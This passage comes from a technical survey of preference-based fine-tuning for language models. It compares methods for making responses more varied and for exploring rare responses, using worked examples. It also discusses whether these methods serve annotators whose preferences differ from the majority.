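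Neither change to the penalty guarantees proportional representation when there are more than two responses. The proofs assume that one set of scores explains everybody's choices, which is false in the earlier example with $x$, $y$ and $z$. There, 60 per cent of annotators like $x$ best and 40 per cent like $y$ best, but a policy that matched the pooled reward model would give $x$ 38 per cent of the time, $y$ 51 per cent and $z$ 11 per cent.

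### Changing the comparisons

Lanchantin and colleagues leave DPO's loss alone and change the pairs it learns from. Engineers who label responses with a reward model usually pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest. Diverse Preference Optimization instead pairs an unusual good response with a common bad one:

1. Generate several responses to a prompt and score them with a reward model.
2. Put every response whose score lies within $\rho$ per cent of the score range from the top into the chosen set, and every response within $\rho$ per cent of the range from the bottom into the rejected set.
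3. Take the most unusual response in the chosen set and the most common one in the rejected set.
4. Train on this pair with the ordinary DPO loss.

Measures of how unusual a response is include its probability under the model, the frequency of its words, and a language-model judge's assessment. Suppose the career prompt produces these five candidates.

| Candidate | Reward | Relative probability |
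|---|---|---|
| 1. Take a course | 10 | 30 |
| 2. Ask for a new project | 9 | 20 |
| 3. Take time off and reconsider | 8 | 2 |
| 4. Stay positive | 3 | 25 |
| 5. An answer to a different question | 0 | 5 |

Ordinary selection pairs candidate 1 with candidate 5. With $\rho = 30$, the chosen set contains the responses that score at least 7 (candidates 1 to 3), and the rejected set contains those that score at most 3 (candidates 4 and 5). Candidate 3 is the least probable in the chosen set and candidate 4 is the most probable in the rejected set, so they form the pair, and training favours time off over staying positive. With $\rho = 10$, the pair is candidates 2 and 5, so training does not reinforce the advice about time off.

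The advice is in the chosen set only because its pooled reward is nearly as high as the best. If most annotators disliked it and its pooled reward were 6, it would fall between the two sets at $\rho = 30$, however much a minority wanted it. The method spreads probability among responses whose pooled reward is already high.

For the imaginary people, 54 per cent of the names, cities and jobs were unique after online training with this method, compared with 9 per cent after online DPO, at about the same quality score. Lanchantin and colleagues also asked for five words that might appear in a story with a given title. With $\rho = 30$, the model used 75 per cent more distinct words than after DPO, and its quality score, which came from an automatic reward model, fell by 6 per cent. When they turned such word lists into whole stories, raising $\rho$ from 1 to 50 increased the number of distinct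 words by 30 per cent and lowered quality by 7 per cent.

Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, keep the pairs but give some of them more influence. They multiply the DPO loss for each pair by

$$\lambda_d\,\delta + \lambda_n\,\nu + \lambda_s\,\xi + \lambda_q\,\gamma,$$

where the four scores describe the chosen response and the $\lambda$s set their importance:

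- Diversity, $\delta$, is its average distance in meaning from the other preferred responses to the prompt.
- Novelty, $\nu$, is how much the spread of meanings among its words differs from the spread in those other responses.
- Surprise, $\xi$, is its perplexity under another language model.
- Quality, $\gamma$, is its score from a reward model.

The weights can change which response wins. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators choose A, which is common and has a weight of 0.4, and 40 choose B, which is unusual and has a weight of 0.8. The weighted votes are 24 for A and 32 for B, so training favours B. This may help a minority that prefers unusual responses, but it hurts a minority that prefers common ones.

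Ismayilzada and colleagues drew over 200,000 human responses and ratings from more than 30 psychological tests of creativity, and trained models on 42,058 English preference pairs. They report that the trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B models wrote more novel, diverse and surprising responses than GPT-4o or models trained with ordinary DPO, and that quality remained high. Both human evaluators and automatic measures supported this. But the training data combine the raters' judgements of each response into a single score, which removes differences in what people find creative before training starts.

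### Changing the reward

Another group of methods pays the policy directly for variety. In *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai and colleagues, 2025), the payment is a bonus for writing text that a small auxiliary network finds hard to predict. After each token, this network predicts a numerical representation of the text so far from the previous representation and the new token. The reward at step $t$ is

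$$r_t = r_t^{(e)} + \eta\, r_t^{(i)}, \qquad r_t^{(i)} = \tfrac12\big\|\hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1})\big\|.$$

Here $r_t^{(e)}$ is the usual reward with its KL penalty, $\phi(s_{t+1})$ is the representation after the new token, $\hat\phi(s_{t+1})$ is the prediction and $\eta$ sets the size of the bonus. The network keeps learning, so the bonus for familiar text shrinks over time. The bonus is zero if the policy picks its most likely token, because a step with one obvious continuation offers little to explore. Bonuses meant to find better responses, covered in the next section, depend instead on uncertainty about the reward.

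Sun and colleagues trained four models to summarise Reddit posts and generated ten summaries for each of 2,000 posts. Each cell below lists the model's figures after supervised fine-tuning, after ordinary RLHF and after RLHF with the bonus.

| Model | Distinct word sequences (higher is more varied) | Similarity of meaning (lower is more varied) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 0.40 / 0.21 / 0.28 | 0.54 / 0.70 / 0.67 | −0.52 / 0.90 / 0.95 |
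| Gemma 7B | 0.36 / 0.12 / 0.14 | 0.54 / 0.76 / 0.75 | 0.62 / 2.02 / 2.02 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.37 / 0.17 / 0.24 | 0.55 / 0.70 / 0.68 | −0.31 / 1.14 / 1.17 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.35 / 0.23 / 0.29 | 0.56 / 0.67 / 0.66 | 2.32 / 3.33 / 3.49 |

The bonus recovered between 8 and 51 per cent of the variety in wording that RLHF had removed, but only 6 to 18 per cent of the variety in meaning. It did not visibly reduce quality, although the quality score came from the same reward model used to train the policy. On a second dataset of general instructions, the reward changed by between −0.03 and +0.11.

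GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (June 2026) propose a method for producing varied responses in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that variety is the rational choice when nobody knows which reward is right, for example because a prompt doesn't reveal what the user wants. They object to entropy terms because, under them, the best policy gives every response some probability, including terrible ones. They also object to diversity bonuses because these can rank a varied policy with low rewards above a less varied one with high rewards.

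They replace the single reward with a distribution $\rho$ over reward functions (unrelated to the threshold $\rho$ above), and score several responses together:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\dots,y_n\sim\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\rho}\Big[\max_i R(x,y_i)\Big].$$

Each reward function counts only the score of the response it rates highest among the $n$. During training, a response gets credit for how much that top score would fall without it. Suppose the policy writes A, A and B. Neither copy of A gets credit from people who want A, since the other copy would do just as well, but B gets full credit from people who want B.

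For example, suppose 60 per cent of users value only A and 40 per cent value only B, and the policy gives A with probability $q$. With $n = 2$, the objective is $0.6\big(1-(1-q)^2\big) + 0.4\big(1-q^2\big)$, which is highest at $q = 0.6$. The best policy gives A and B in the same proportions as users prefer them, and never gives a response that nobody wants. With $n = 1$, the best policy always gives A, and with $n = 4$ it gives A 53 per cent of the time.

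A model may still never produce the response that a small group prefers. If three groups of 60, 30 and 10 per cent each want a different response, then under the formula that GX-Chen and colleagues derive for $n = 2$, the model produces the first response 67 per cent of the time, the second 33 per cent and the third never. The third appears only when $n$ is at least 4. When $n = 4$, the shares are 51, 38 and 11 per cent.

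In the simplest test, one reward function rewarded a small model for writing numbers with the same parity (odd or even) as the last number in the prompt, and another rewarded the opposite parity. With ordinary training, the model learned nothing because the rewards cancelled out. With the new method, it learned to produce both kinds of answer. In a test on mathematics problems, four reward functions each accepted correct answers within a different range of lengths. Ordinary training produced answers mostly between 400 and 1,600 characters, while the new method produced answers in all four ranges with the same overall accuracy.

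The method needs a set of reward functions as input. The mixture models described earlier could supply one per group, but the functions' scales would have to be comparable, as with MaxMin. GX-Chen and colleagues use the same objective for differences between people and for uncertainty about a single true reward. In one test, eight automatic judges disagreed about the correct answer to a mathematics problem, and some were wrong. More labels would settle that kind of disagreement, and the policy should then become less varied, but it should stay varied if users want different things.

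### Whether variety reaches minorities

A model can score higher on diversity without giving users in a minority a response they want. If a user who prefers B asks the career question four times, the policy trained with $\beta = 0.1$ has a 0.8 per cent chance of giving B at least once. Soft Preference Learning with $\alpha = 0.2$ raises that to 16 per cent, and preference matching to 87 per cent. A method that only taught the model to phrase practical steps in hundreds of ways would improve every measure of wording diversity but leave the chance of getting B at 0.8 per cent.

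GX-Chen and colleagues came closest to checking this by counting how many responses satisfied each of the competing preferences. But they had written those preferences themselves, as rules about parity or length, without human annotators. Slocum and colleagues measured the spread of political stances without comparing it with the opinions of any population. Xiao and colleagues compared their policies with a pooled reward model rather than with any group's preferences.

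The remaining studies measured variety and quality without grouping people by what they wanted. Lanchantin and colleagues counted distinct names and words, Ismayilzada and colleagues measured creativity, and Sun and colleagues had both GPT-4 and human judges pick the more varied of two sets of responses. A judge can correctly call a set varied even if every response assumes the user should stay in the job.

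The Meta study of 21 models, described earlier, offers a better template. It counted how often a set of four responses included each value. Repeating that count on a policy before and after applying one of these remedies would show whether the added variety includes responses that a real minority prefers.

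## Exploring new responses when annotators are assumed to agree

A varied policy gives annotators more kinds of response to compare, but it doesn't select comparisons by how much the model would learn from them, as active exploration does. Nearly all active exploration methods assume that annotators share one reward, so the only uncertainty about a response is how good it is.

### What passive sampling misses

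Suppose the career prompt has only two answers: A, the usual list of practical steps, and C, the better answer from the coverage example, which the reference model gives once in a million attempts. If C's reward is 1 higher than A's, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of giving C by $e^{1/\beta}$. It gives C about 2 per cent of the time when $\beta = 0.1$, so missing C does little harm, but 99.8 per cent of the time when $\beta = 0.05$.

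Passive sampling finds C equally slowly in both cases, because DPO learns nothing about C until it appears in a comparison.

Xie and colleagues quantify the exponential delay mentioned earlier. For any $\beta$ below about 0.087, they construct a case with two possible responses in which online DPO can stay at least 1/8 below the best objective value for $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds, with a probability that doesn't shrink as $\beta$ falls. With one comparison per round, that is 6 rounds at $\beta = 0.05$ and 134,000 at $\beta = 0.01$. Offline DPO and DPO in large batches have the same problem.

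Theorists usually measure the cost of such delays by regret. If $J_\beta(\pi)$ is the average reward of policy $\pi$ minus its KL penalty, the regret after $T$ rounds is

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[J_\beta(\pi^*) - J_\beta(\pi_t)\big].$$

A policy stuck 1/8 short of the best has a regret of 125 after 1,000 rounds and 1,250 after 10,000. If regret grows only with $\sqrt{T}$, the average shortfall per round shrinks, halving each time the number of rounds quadruples. Regret counts every policy used, including those that tried poor responses to learn about them. A developer who will release only one policy cares more about the best policy used, which is at least as good as the average.

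### Optimism

An optimistic learner treats an uncertain response as if it were as good as the evidence allows. If the response really is good, the learner has found a better answer, and if it isn't, the comparison corrects the mistake. Xie and colleagues build this principle into online DPO with Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO). In each round $t$:

1. The current policy writes one response to a prompt $x_t$, and the reference model writes another, $\tilde y_t$.
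2. An annotator compares the two, and the result joins the data.
3. The next policy is the one that minimises

$$\alpha\sum_{i\le t}\log\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i)\;-\;\sum_{i\le t}\log\sigma\big(s_\pi(x_i,y_{w,i})-s_\pi(x_i,y_{l,i})\big),$$

where $s_\pi$ is again $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The right-hand sum gives the ordinary DPO loss. The left-hand sum is XPO's addition, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. Because training minimises the whole expression, the positive sign on $\log\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i)$ lowers the probability of responses that the reference model wrote. Probabilities sum to 1, so other responses become more likely.

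To see why this counts as optimism, recall that for the best policy

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(\tilde y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tilde y\mid x)} = r(x,\tilde y)-\beta\log Z(x),$$

and that $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the highest value of the objective that any policy can reach on the prompt. If the reward of $\tilde y$ is fixed, a lower probability for $\tilde y$ implies a larger $Z(x)$. The policy then behaves as if there were something better to say.

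The size of this optimism depends on the data. Take the prompt with only A and C, and suppose the reference model has written A in all $N$ rounds. The policy wrote C in $n$ of them, and C won a share $p$ of those comparisons. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero shows that the policy's implied rewards predict a win rate for C of

$$\hat p = p+\frac{N}{n}\cdot\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\,\pi(C).$$

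If $\alpha/\beta = 0.001$ and the policy now nearly always gives C, the prediction is 10 percentage points too high when C has appeared in 10 of 1,000 comparisons, and 0.2 points too high when it has appeared in 500 of them.

Xie and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the best policy $\hat\pi$ from $T$ rounds satisfies, up to a constant factor,

$$J_\beta(\pi^*)-J_\beta(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;(V_{\max}+R_{\max})\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\,\log(|\Pi|T/\delta)\,\log^2 T}{T}}.$$

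The theorem rests on four assumptions:

- Choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with one reward, which lies between 0 and $R_{\max}$.
- The set $\Pi$ of policies that training can produce contains the best policy.
- For every policy in $\Pi$ and every response, $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ lies between $-V_{\max}/\beta$ and $V_{\max}/\beta$.
- Training finds the exact minimum of the loss, with a suitable $\alpha$.

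Coverability, $C_{\text{cov}}$, is the largest ratio of any policy's probability for a response to the response's probability in the data, when the data come from the distribution that makes this ratio smallest. For A and C it is at most 2, because data split equally between them give each a probability of 1/2. If the data come from the reference model, the ratio can be as high as a million. This is how XPO avoids the factor of $e^{1/\beta}$.

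Exact minimisation is a strong assumption. XPO's added term makes the loss non-convex, so gradient descent may settle in a poor local minimum, and Xie and colleagues expect the problem to get harder as $\beta$ shrinks. In the example, if each response had its own adjustable parameter, the added term's gradient would be proportional to $\pi(C)$, which starts at one in a million. At the exact minimum, the policy would try C at once, but small training steps would barely move the policy towards that minimum. A neural network might get there faster, since lowering the probability of one answer also affects related ones, but the theorem doesn't describe that process.

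### When a bonus changes nothing

Two similar methods appeared at almost the same time as XPO. SELM (self-exploring language models) adds the same term as XPO. VPO (value-incentivised preference optimisation) instead averages $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses from a fixed calibration distribution. Xie and colleagues point out that SELM was presented without a bound on the number of comparisons, and that VPO's guarantee covers only linear rewards and still depends exponentially on the KL parameter.

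The theory behind SELM and VPO has a flaw, according to Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*. It fits a reward to the comparisons while favouring rewards under which some policy would do well:

$$\min_r\;\Big[\mathcal{L}(r)-\kappa\max_\pi J_\beta(\pi,r)\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual Bradley–Terry loss and $\kappa$ sets the size of the bonus. Li and colleagues prove that, with the ordinary KL penalty, this bonus has no effect on the policy. The reason is that Bradley–Terry determines the rewards for a prompt only up to an added constant. Adding 10 to every reward for a prompt raises the best achievable objective by 10, but it changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy. Fitting the reward can therefore increase the bonus by any amount without making the policy explore.

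With some other penalties, the bonus does harm. One such penalty is the forward KL divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi)$ over the reference model's responses. The bonus then reduces to the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the same responses, which is highest when the policy copies the reference model. The bonus therefore favours responses the reference model already tends to produce.

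The methods as implemented avoid this problem. Suppose the rewards for each prompt must average to zero over the reference model's responses, which leaves no free constant. Then $\beta\log Z(x)$ equals $-\beta$ times the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over those responses, and subtracting it from the loss produces XPO's term, apart from a constant. Li and colleagues also conclude that the practical versions are sound, because all three are special cases of their General Exploratory Bonus (GEB).

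GEB requires that a bonus push a response's probability up less, or down more, the more often past policies have given that response. Past policies are hard to track, so Li and colleagues use the reference model in their place. One version for the usual KL penalty adds

$$-\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\pi(y\mid x)$$

to the quantity being maximised. The derivative with respect to $\pi(y\mid x)$ is $-\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. If the reference model gives A 90 per cent of the time and B 10 per cent, the bonus therefore pushes A's probability down nine times as hard as B's.

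However, a response that the reference model rarely gives is not necessarily uncertain. This bonus doesn't use the comparison data, so it favours B just as strongly even if annotators have already compared it a thousand times, although those comparisons will outweigh the bonus in the overall loss.

### Counting past comparisons

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*, make the bonus depend on the data. They begin with a linear reward, $r(x,y)=\theta^\top\phi(x,y)$, and work out which weights $\theta$ remain plausible after the comparisons so far. Using the highest plausible reward instead of the best estimate adds a term that is large for responses unlike those in the data. If every prompt–response pair has its own separate feature, the term depends only on $N(x,y)$, the number of times the pair has appeared. The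 objective of count-based online preference optimisation (COPO) is then to maximise

$$-\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\!\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{N(x,y)+\lambda}}\right].$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the quantity in brackets is 1 for a response nobody has compared, 0.5 after 3 appearances and 0.1 after 99.

A language model rarely writes the same long response twice, so nearly all literal counts would be zero. COPO instead estimates a count that similar responses share. It assigns a random sign, $+1$ or $-1$, to each response that enters the data, and a small network learns to predict that sign from the language model's representation of the text. The best prediction is the average of the signs assigned to similar responses. The average of $n$ random signs has an expected square of $1/n$, so the size of the prediction indicates roughly how many similar responses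 there have been. Assigning several independent signs to each response makes the estimate steadier.

Bai and colleagues prove that regret grows with $\sqrt{T}$, apart from logarithmic factors, when the reward is linear. The bound also grows with the number of features. In the case that produces exact counts, every possible pair of prompt and response has its own feature, so the bound is useless for a language model. The guarantee therefore supports the general idea better than it supports COPO itself.

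Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object that most earlier bonuses average over the current policy's responses, which past comparisons may cover poorly. After a few unlucky comparisons, a policy may nearly stop giving a good kind of response and take many rounds to return to it. Their method, DEPO, keeps a record of which differences between responses annotators have already judged. For a pair $y,y'$, let $\psi=\phi(x,y)-\phi(x,y')$, where $\phi$ is the reference model's internal representation of the response, compressed to 512 numbers. DEPO computes

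$$V_t=\lambda I+\sum_{s\le t}\psi_s\psi_s^\top,\qquad b_t=c_t\sqrt{\psi^\top V_t^{-1}\psi}.$$

The radius $b_t$ estimates how far off the predicted reward gap might be, and $c_t$ sets its scale. Suppose there are two features, $\lambda=1$, and annotators have made 99 comparisons between responses that differed by one unit in practical detail and none between responses that differed in emotional support. The radius is $0.1c_t$ for another one-unit difference in detail and $c_t$ for a one-unit difference in support.

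In principle, the policy gains by moving towards responses with a large radius. The loss that Zhang, Tang and colleagues actually optimise uses stored responses to avoid fresh sampling, and it works differently. It rewards the policy for

$$\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)}+b\right),$$

where $y'$ is a response from an earlier policy. Since $b$ doesn't depend on the policy being trained, it affects only how strongly the term pushes up the probability of $y'$. With $b=2$, the slope of $\sigma$ falls from 0.25 to 0.10 for a response that is as likely as it was under the reference model. It rises from 0.10 to 0.25 for one whose $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ has dropped to $-2$. The practical version therefore helps restore uncertain responses that training has suppressed, which fits its stated purpose, but it does less for uncertain responses that training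 has left alone.

The theoretical gain is also doubtful. The exploration part of DEPO's regret bound is generally proportional to $d\sqrt T$, where $d$ is the number of features. Zhang, Tang and colleagues present a leading term of $\sqrt{dT/\gamma}$ as an improvement when the comparisons are diverse, meaning that the average of $\psi\psi^\top$ is at least $\gamma$ in every direction. But they assume that $\psi$ has length at most 1, so $\gamma$ cannot exceed $1/d$ and this term is at least $d\sqrt T$. The special bound is therefore never better than the general one, except perhaps in its logarithmic factors.

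### Large reward gaps

XPO's guarantee contains the factor $e^{2R_{\max}}$. Halving the shortfall takes four times as many rounds, so the number of rounds needed grows with the square of this factor. The square is about 55 for a reward range of 1 and 485 million for a range of 5. The bounds for COPO and DEPO also grow exponentially with the largest allowed reward.

The exponential factor comes from the shape of the Bradley–Terry curve. With a reward gap of 10, the better response wins 99.995 per cent of comparisons, and with a gap of 11 it wins 99.998 per cent, so telling the two gaps apart requires a huge number of labels. Xie and colleagues regard the factor as intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model and note that all earlier guarantees contain it.

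POPO, a method from 2025, avoids the exponential factor by measuring regret in win rates instead of rewards, as Zhang, Tang and colleagues explain. If two policies' responses beat a third policy's 99.995 and 99.998 per cent of the time, their regret differs by 0.00003 per round, so there is little need to distinguish them. Measuring regret this way suits a developer who wants responses that people choose, but it no longer guarantees the highest reward, which matters if a rare choice reflects a very large benefit. DEPO uses the same measure, but its confidence radius brings the exponential factor back.

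### Choosing a pair with many reward models

Another approach does not change the policy's loss, but chooses the best pair of responses to send to an annotator. It needs a reward model that also estimates its uncertainty, usually an ensemble of reward models that all fit the existing labels but give different scores where labels are scarce. The table shows the scores that four members of a small ensemble might give to four candidate responses.

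| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1.5 | −4 | 1.5 | −4 |

Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, picks a model at random and takes the response that model ranks highest. To form a pair, the program repeats the draw until it gets a different response. Here the pair is always A and C, because model 1 ranks C highest and the others rank A highest. Dwaracherla and colleagues used this rule in their 2024 study of exploration, in which they updated the reward model but kept the language model fixed.

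An information-directed rule instead picks the pair of responses for which the ensemble's models differ most in their predicted probability that one beats the other. The variance of this probability is 0.11 for A and C but 0.16 for B and D, so the annotator sees B and D, although no model ranks either of them first. This rule can provide more information about the reward overall, but it can also use labels on mediocre responses. Sampling the candidates from an improving policy reduces that waste.

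Asghari and colleagues use the information-directed rule. They start with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and give its reward model 100 extra scoring heads. Each head sums the outputs of two small networks, one with fixed random weights and one that learns from the labels. With enough labels for a kind of response, the trained networks learn to cancel out the random ones and the heads agree; otherwise, the random differences remain. For each prompt, the program samples 16 responses, finds the pair with the highest variance and asks for a label. It updates the reward model and the policy after every 64 prompts.

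One of their prompts asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The pair of responses with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." Only the second comparison can teach the model much about how to answer.

During online training, the policy's performance would rise for a while and then collapse. They prevented this without slowing learning by adding a small positive constant, which they call an affirmative nudge, to the training signal for every response.

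The method matched offline training on 200,000 labels while using fewer than 20,000. Only part of that reduction comes from choosing informative pairs, because the method also updates the policy continually and uses the nudge. The fairest test of the selection rule is a comparison with online training that picks two of the 16 responses at random. The information-directed version did better, but Asghari and colleagues show the difference only as curves and don't say how many labels the rule saved.

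A reward model, rather than people, supplied the labels and judged the final win rates on 1,000 new prompts. The model was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. It gives each response one score and draws choices from the Bradley–Terry formula, so repeated choices between the same two responses differ only through random error. Asghari and colleagues also predict that, at a million labels, their method would need a thousandth as many labels as offline training. They got that figure by extending fitted curves, and checking it would require offline training on a billion labels, 5,000 times as many as they used.

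### Exploring in Nash learning

Nash learning seeks a policy that no rival beats. It doesn't need a shared reward, but it has the same difficulty with rare responses. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies INPO, a method that repeatedly compares its own responses and updates the policy from the results. The paper constructs a case in which, with probability at least $1-\delta$, INPO stays a fixed distance from the solution until it has drawn more than about $\tfrac14\delta e^{1/(4\beta)}$ samples, which is about 6,700 for $\beta=0.02$ and $\delta=0.1$.

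Exploration is harder when an algorithm seeks an unbeaten policy than when it maximises a reward. As well as finding good responses, the algorithm has to find responses that would beat its current policy, which that policy may never produce. Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO) therefore trains a second policy, the explorer. ENPO looks for an alternative policy that resembles the main policy on the pairs collected so far, and trains the explorer to produce responses that would reveal the largest difference between the main policy and the alternative. It then includes the explorer's responses in the next round of comparisons.

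ENPO also adds a term to the main policy's loss, with the opposite sign to XPO's. This term raises the probability of the policy's own recent responses, which keeps each update small. The main policy can stay close to those responses because the explorer generates the new ones.

Nan and colleagues prove that ENPO's regret grows with $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors and a measure of the problem's complexity, and doesn't depend exponentially on $1/\beta$. They assume a finite set of policies that contains nearly every update the theory requires. The guarantee requires many comparisons, because each round compares every stored response with fresh samples from the current policy. With the theorem's settings, round 100 alone needs about a million. A variant called BENPO reduces the growth of regret to $\log T$, but must solve a full two-player game in every round.

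For real language models, Nan and colleagues replace the search for an explorer with DENPO, an approximation that needs less computation. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct for three rounds on 20,000 prompts each and repeated every run three times. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges responses, with an adjustment for length, DENPO won 44.3 per cent of comparisons at INPO's default step size, against INPO's 45.8. With steps eight times as large, DENPO reached 47.9 per cent while INPO fell to 26.8. DENPO's advantage thus came from working better with larger steps. The comparison changes both the cautious term and the explorer, so the advantage may come more from the cautious term.

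The labels in this experiment came from a reward model that scores each response. Such scores can't produce the cyclic preferences that motivate Nash learning, so the experiment doesn't test DENPO where a general preference function matters most.

### Gains over passive sampling

The table compares win rates for passive and active exploration after three rounds of training. The labels came from reward or preference models.

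| Study | Model | Test | Passive | Active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | AlpacaEval 2 | DPO 27.3% | XPO 29.4% |
| Xie and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Arena-Hard | DPO 24.9% | XPO 27.2% |
| Li and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | AlpacaEval 2, judged by GPT-4 | DPO 25.7% | GEB 24.9–28.3% |
| Li and colleagues | Mistral Instruct v0.3 | Against the original model, judged by a reward model | DPO 78.4% | GEB 79.7–81.0% |
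| Zhang, Tang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | AlpacaEval 2 | DPO 36.1% | XPO 38.2%, POPO 40.1%, DEPO 41.6% |
| Nan and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2, judged by GPT-4 Turbo | INPO 45.8% | DENPO 47.9% |

Most of these gains are small. Xie and colleagues warn that win rates can vary by 3 to 4 points between training runs that differ only in random seed, which is more than XPO's lead of about 2 points. In Li and colleagues' tests against the original models, XPO was 1.3 points better than DPO with Mistral and 0.7 points worse with Llama. DEPO's lead of 5.4 points over DPO is more convincing, since the reported variation is about 0.6 points. But passive DPO scored 10 points higher in the DEPO study than in Li and colleagues', although both started from a similar version of Llama 3 8B, so other training choices evidently matter at least as much as the exploration bonus.

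Bai and colleagues also report that COPO outperformed several online methods on Zephyr and Llama 3 models. All the models in these experiments are small and date from 2024 or earlier.

Exploration should help most when good responses are rare. Li and colleagues tested this by training on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to 12,000 mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-7B had failed to solve in two attempts. Averaged across three benchmarks, the model solved 57 per cent of problems in at least one of 16 attempts after DPO and 62 to 63 per cent after GEB. Zhang, Tang and colleagues found a similar pattern in programming, where the winner of each comparison was the program that passed more tests. Models trained with DEPO solved 18.8 per cent of medium problems, compared with 14.5 per cent for DPO, but the gap was smaller on the hardest problems, at 9.7 and 8.7 per cent. In both studies a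 program could check the answers, so there was a single standard of success that didn't depend on taste.

The evidence that the bonuses make ordinary responses more varied is weaker. In Li and colleagues' last round, 27.0% of two-word sequences were distinct with DPO, and between 26.9% and 27.4% with GEB. But DEPO's comparisons were spread more evenly over the 512 features than DPO's, scoring 0.81 against 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfectly even.

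Theoretical and experimental results also differ on which responses to pair. Xie and colleagues argue that one response should come from a fixed source such as the reference model, because taking both from the current policy can stop exploration when $\beta$ is small. Zhang, Tang and colleagues got better results by taking both from the current policy, with a win rate of 92.5 per cent compared with 91.7. They suggest that a response from the original model is often too easy to beat, so the model being trained learns little from the comparison. Both could be right, since using a fixed source protects against the worst case even if taking both responses from the current policy gives more useful labels in an ordinary run.

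### Where the methods assume one reward

Each of these methods treats all annotators as a single annotator at a particular point. If annotators differ, a method may wrongly count their disagreement as uncertainty.

| Method | Where it assumes a shared reward |
|---|---|
| XPO, SELM and VPO | DPO's implied reward gives each response one score, whoever judges it, and the added term raises the value expected from that score |
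| GEB | The Bradley–Terry loss fits one reward, and the bonus depends on the policy that follows from it |
| COPO | One set of weights $\theta$ describes every annotator, and the counts don't record who made a comparison |
| DEPO | One set of weights determines every reward gap, and $V_t$ combines everybody's comparisons |
| Posterior sampling and the information-directed method | Each model in the ensemble is a complete reward for everyone, and the labels are meant to show which is right |
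| ENPO, BENPO and DENPO | None, but they use a single pooled win probability for each pair of responses |

Only the ENPO family works with a general preference function, so only it can represent majority preferences that form a cycle. But the function $P(a\succ b\mid x)$ depends only on the prompt and the two responses, not on the annotator. ENPO's explorer therefore searches for responses that could beat the policy in a pooled vote. A response that 10 per cent of annotators strongly prefer is not a target of this search if the other 90 per cent would vote against it.

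## Exploring when annotators differ

Annotators may split evenly between two responses because too few have compared them, or because many have and their preferences differ. More votes on the same pair help only in the first case. A method that treats every split as uncertainty will keep collecting votes on a pair after there are enough to show that annotators disagree.

Suppose four annotators split 2–2 between practical steps and time off on the career prompt, while 400 annotators split 200–200 on a similar prompt. If every possible share of the population was equally plausible beforehand, the four votes leave a 95 per cent interval of 15 to 85 per cent for the share who would choose practical steps. The 400 votes narrow it to between 45 and 55 per cent. The next vote is a coin toss on either prompt, but for different reasons. If $p$ is the unknown share and $y$ is the next vote (1 for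 practical steps, 0 for time off), then

$$\operatorname{Var}(y) = \mathbb{E}\big[p(1-p)\big] + \operatorname{Var}(p).$$

The term $\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]$ comes from disagreement and random error, and would remain even if we knew $p$ exactly. $\operatorname{Var}(p)$ is the epistemic part, which comes from a lack of data.

| Votes | Variance of the next vote | From disagreement or random error | From lack of data |
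|---|---|---|---|
| 2–2 | 0.25 | 0.214 | 0.036 |
| 200–200 | 0.25 | 0.249 | 0.001 |

Some methods use only the total. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty estimates for reward models from ETH Zurich, mentions several that treat a small gap between two predicted rewards as uncertainty. The gap is zero on both prompts, so such a rule would give the 401st vote the same value as the fifth. The count-based bonus in COPO and the confidence radius in DEPO avoid this mistake because both shrink as comparisons accumulate, however people vote.

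But those bonuses can also shrink too early. After 400 votes they are close to zero, even though we still don't know whether all 400 people are unsure or two groups of 200 hold firm, opposite views. Asking some of the same annotators an equivalent question would distinguish the two cases.

Whether to ask depends on the developer's objective. Finding the single policy with the highest win rate requires only the share of votes, which the 400 votes already give to within about five points. To give each user a separate policy, the developer needs to know which group each newcomer belongs to, and can't learn that from other people's votes.

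### Estimating the two kinds of uncertainty

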